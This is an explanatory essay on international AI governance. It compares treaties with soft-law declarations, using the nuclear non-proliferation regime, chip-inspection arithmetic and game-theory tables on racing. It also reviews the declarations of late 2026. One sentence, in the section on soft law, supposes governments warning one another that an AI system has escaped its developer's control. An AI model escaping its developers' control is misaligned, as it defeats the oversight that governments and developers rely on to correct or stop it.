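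Resilience may need binding rules too, like the screening law that several DNA suppliers asked for. A hospital that delays its software repairs endangers its patients as well as its budget. Kapoor and colleagues do not reject regulation, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They disagree with Bengio and colleagues mostly about where to put the main effort, and partly about how soon AI will be able to improve itself.

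Evidence could narrow that last disagreement. STABL, a research organisation founded by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, plans to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In its first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the leading agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues want these tests to give early warning of faster progress. A legislature could also use the results to decide when stricter duties should begin.

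## Treaties or declarations: the dispute over international AI rules

California can sue an AI developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but no court can hold China or the United States to a rule that its government has rejected. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let them leave. The UN Security Council can impose duties on states without their consent, but China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions.

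A treaty can still do more than a declaration. It usually obliges a government to pass laws that bind its companies, and it can give foreign inspectors a right to enter. Inspection is especially important because a government that limits its AI development will want to know that its rivals are doing the same.

### The nuclear bargain

People who want an AI treaty often point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). It lets the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons. They may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, but must let the IAEA check that they do not divert it to bombs.

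International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards resemble an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the accounts, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. If it finds a breach, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

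The treaty contains little of this detail. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an AI treaty proposal from If Anyone Builds It, points out that each country settled the specifics of inspection with the IAEA. It predicts that an AI treaty would likewise leave many of its numbers to separate documents.

Soft law fills some of the gaps. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines list the materials and equipment that members should sell only under safeguards. The guidelines are not binding, but governments apply them through their own export laws, so a company that ignores them can face prosecution. But members can set the guidelines aside, as they did for India in 2008.

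### What the treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty helped keep the number low by giving governments a way to check that their neighbours were not secretly building a bomb, which removed one reason to build their own. Other causes also mattered, since bombs are expensive and many countries relied on American protection instead.

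| State | What happened | Weakness exposed |
|---|---|---|
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Never joined, and acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it | The treaty binds only states that consent |
| Iraq | Joined, then ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors mostly checked what Iraq had declared |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | A state can leave |
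| Iran | Hid an enrichment plant that an opposition group exposed in 2002, and the IAEA's board found it in breach in 2005 and 2025 | Finding a breach does not settle what to do about it |

After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. States can choose whether to accept it, and about 140 have done so.

The inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples they took in 1992 showed that the government had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. This was eleven years before North Korea left the treaty. After that discovery, other governments tried sanctions, aid and negotiation but did not stop the programme. Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's finding in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so the attacks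 made it harder to find out what remained of its programme.

### What an AI inspector could count

Nuclear material is hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it to check that none is missing. An AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and an inspector would find nothing missing.

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Ordinary power reactors usually need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. Inspectors would have no comparable measurement for AI, because the same model may help one user design a medicine and another attack a hospital's computers.

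The advanced chips used to train models are probably the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor national rules that could include risk assessments, approval before training and reports on how data centres are used. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. This would give the agency some leverage over countries that import chips, but much less over those that can make their own.

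*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the growing number of such proposals and recommends a treaty that applies once training exceeds a set amount of computing. Such a threshold would become harder to enforce every year, because training an equally capable model takes less and less computing. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not shrunk nearly as fast. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. If training became 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a developer could produce an equally capable model in the same time with about 2,100 chips after three years and 330 after five. A data centre with 32,000 chips is hard to hide, but 330 chips would fit in an ordinary building.

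Chip inspections would therefore work best in their first few years. They might still delay the spread of a dangerous capability long enough for hospitals and water companies to fix their software.

The NPT also lets the strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the countries in the lead. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. But the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

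Those missiles belonged to governments, but Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can design rules, partly by choosing which models to release. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore need stronger laws at home than the American states have passed.

### The case for a treaty

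Several lawyers and former officials called for international rules in the autumn of 2026. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that governments should respond to technology executives' warnings with urgent legal efforts. Koh is a former legal adviser of the US State Department.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü led the organisation that enforces the treaty against chemical weapons. By 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But they could not check what members hid, and the organisation's own investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons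 after joining.

Infectious disease is a less encouraging precedent. Binding international regulations require governments to report a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the World Health Organization cannot send investigators into a country without permission. That was one reason outsiders learned so little about how COVID-19 began.

Such precedents show that states sometimes accept binding limits, but not that the United States and China would accept them on AI. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

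Whether they are right depends largely on how dangerous the race is. Suppose two countries can each either race to build a much more powerful AI system or hold back. If both race or both hold back, each gains 50. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 200, whoever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percentage points higher if both race than if only one does, because they hurry. The table shows the average result for one country.

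| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 50 | −20 |
| 10% | Race | 80 | 10 |
| 30% | Hold back | 50 | −60 |
| 30% | Race | 40 | −30 |

When the chance is 10 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Careless AI teams fall into the same trap in the model by Han and colleagues. Once the chance rises above 25 per cent, for example to 30 per cent, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

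An article in Fortune (2026) compares the second situation to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who stays, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned will go after a rabbit. In the table's second case, a country should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will do the same.

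A bleaker analysis from the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. In the example, if racing alone were worth 200 instead of 100, a country would race against a restrained rival unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 75 per cent. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, partly because neither of two evenly matched countries can count on winning.

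Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if leaders in both countries believe the danger is large compared with the gains from winning the race. A government that thinks AI will stay controllable may understand the argument and still race.

### What inspection adds

Inspection can make restraint worthwhile even when the danger is smaller. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a country that cheats gets 10 instead of 80 if inspectors catch it early enough for the other country to start racing too. If inspectors succeed more than about 43 per cent of the time, cheating is worth less on average than the 50 from holding back, even without a world authority to punish it.

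*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), the sequel to Martin and Kelly's article, argues that countries could verify, report and independently audit limits on AI. Inspectors would need to detect breaches early, because discovering a forbidden training run after it has finished would be too late to take away the developer's advantage. The threat to resume racing is also dangerous, because carrying it out would double the chance of catastrophe in the example.

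In the example, a country's choice depends on knowing what its rival is doing, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. States usually admit inspectors under a treaty, but not always. In Stockholm in 1986, 35 states agreed on a follow-up to the Helsinki Final Act. Neither document was legally binding, but the new one let members inspect one another's military activities at short notice, up to three times a year in each country. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise in 1987. Soft law can therefore include serious verification if governments want it to.

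### The case against global control

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls proposals for a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that many nations would never agree to give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. He therefore wants the United States to keep talking to other countries about dangerous uses while making sure its own technology matches theirs. He thinks soft law may be the only option even where precaution might be justified.

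The NPT is partial evidence against that prediction, because more than 180 countries have agreed to forgo a powerful weapon that others kept. But most of them had no bomb and little prospect of one. The United States and China already lead in AI and expect to profit from it, so they would be much harder to persuade.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. This helps explain why governments might refuse a treaty and why those that signed one would demand strict inspection.

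Thierer also objects that global control could create dangers worse than those it was meant to prevent. Some proposals would require mass surveillance of research and computing, and Thierer cites a call for governments to consider airstrikes on data centres. The nuclear record supports this concern. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a far worse war.

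That is a strong argument against using force to uphold an AI treaty, but a weaker one against a treaty whose members can only inspect, publish what they find and stop limiting their own AI development. Thierer's alternative also has a drawback, because the race continues if every government insists on matching its rivals.

Soft law also faces the problem of trust. A government that would break a treaty for fear of falling behind has at least as much reason to break a declaration. Soft law is better suited to matters where governments gain little by cheating, such as warning one another that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. Even then, a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl.

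### Soft law that a treaty can take over

In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen would prefer a treaty but think international governance of AI cannot wait for one. They want governments and professional bodies to set up soft-law arrangements now that a treaty could later build on.

Their plan has five parts:

1. A neutral technical organisation that tracks which laws and standards are winning the widest acceptance.
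2. A body with limited powers to enforce global standards.
3. Methods for certifying that an organisation meets those standards.
4. Software and other tools for auditing AI systems.
5. A Global AI Observatory that gives policymakers independent information about the technology and its risks.

Only the second proposal needs a treaty. Wallach and colleagues think the observatory would benefit from one too, but could start without it. They also noted that there was no comprehensive international register of AI incidents. A voluntary register would be a useful test of their approach. Its founders would have to agree on what counts as an incident, write a common reporting form and hire staff to analyse the reports. A later treaty could make reporting compulsory and keep the same definition, form and staff.

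Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as soft law that prepared the way for treaties. The precedent is encouraging, but the process was slow. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it took effect 28 years later, in 1976, whereas AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

A voluntary arrangement can also become a reason not to negotiate a treaty. When governments adopted the Vienna Declaration instead of amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, they kept a shared aim but gave no outsider new power to enforce it. To keep a declaration from replacing a treaty, governments could include a date for starting treaty negotiations, or agree in advance which findings would require them to negotiate.

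### The declarations of late 2026

Governments and companies produced or proposed several new soft-law instruments in less than a month.

| Instrument | Who is behind it | What it includes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six governments and ten companies | Ways to shut models down, outside testing and shared warnings of serious incidents | Deadlines, common limits on risk, and the signatures of the United States and China |
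| Call for a global framework, 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Rules for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | An agreed text, and any power to make governments negotiate |
| Manchester Compact, announced 30 November | The British government | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | An agreed text, and the consent of other governments |
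| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, with AI companies | Ten principles, including human responsibility for the most serious decisions | Enforcement, and a clear account of who is committed |

The Paris Call is the most specific of these. The text France published begins with the shared responsibility to build AI that is safe and widely available (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). It adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, copy titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

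OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The text calls for outside testing only "where appropriate", so a developer can decide that testing is not appropriate. Sharing warnings is more promising, because a treaty could later make it mandatory. The signatories would first need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how quickly to report it.

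The Dumfries House Principles offer less for a treaty to build on. The Ditchley Foundation published them three months after King Charles gathered technology leaders at his Scottish estate in September. The principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

It is unclear who has signed the UK's 10 AI rules. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, whereas Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories. Six of the companies in the White House's Joint Commitment at least put their names to particular controls. It is hard even to shame a company for breaking a rule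 if nobody knows whether it accepted the rule.

The Manchester Compact is still a plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office said Britain would pursue the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20. The United States and China are both members, which makes the G20 a better place than Paris to seek their agreement. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain may have to weaken the text to get every member to accept it, and G20 communiqués are not binding.

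Soft law does not need ratification, but governments still have to agree to it, and some do not. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain found it too vague on global governance, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

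Guterres's call goes furthest because it includes independent oversight and addresses every country. It followed the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where governments and companies spent two days discussing how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026).

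Governments could easily miss Guterres's one-year deadline. The earlier Global Call for AI Red Lines asked them to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, and by September they had not done so, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A treaty on reporting AI incidents, like the one on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl, might be possible within the year. Limits on training would take longer and would need the support of both China and the United States, where President Trump's administration has so far opposed them. China formally proposed an international AI institution in July 2025, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, but admitting the institution's inspectors would be a much harder step.
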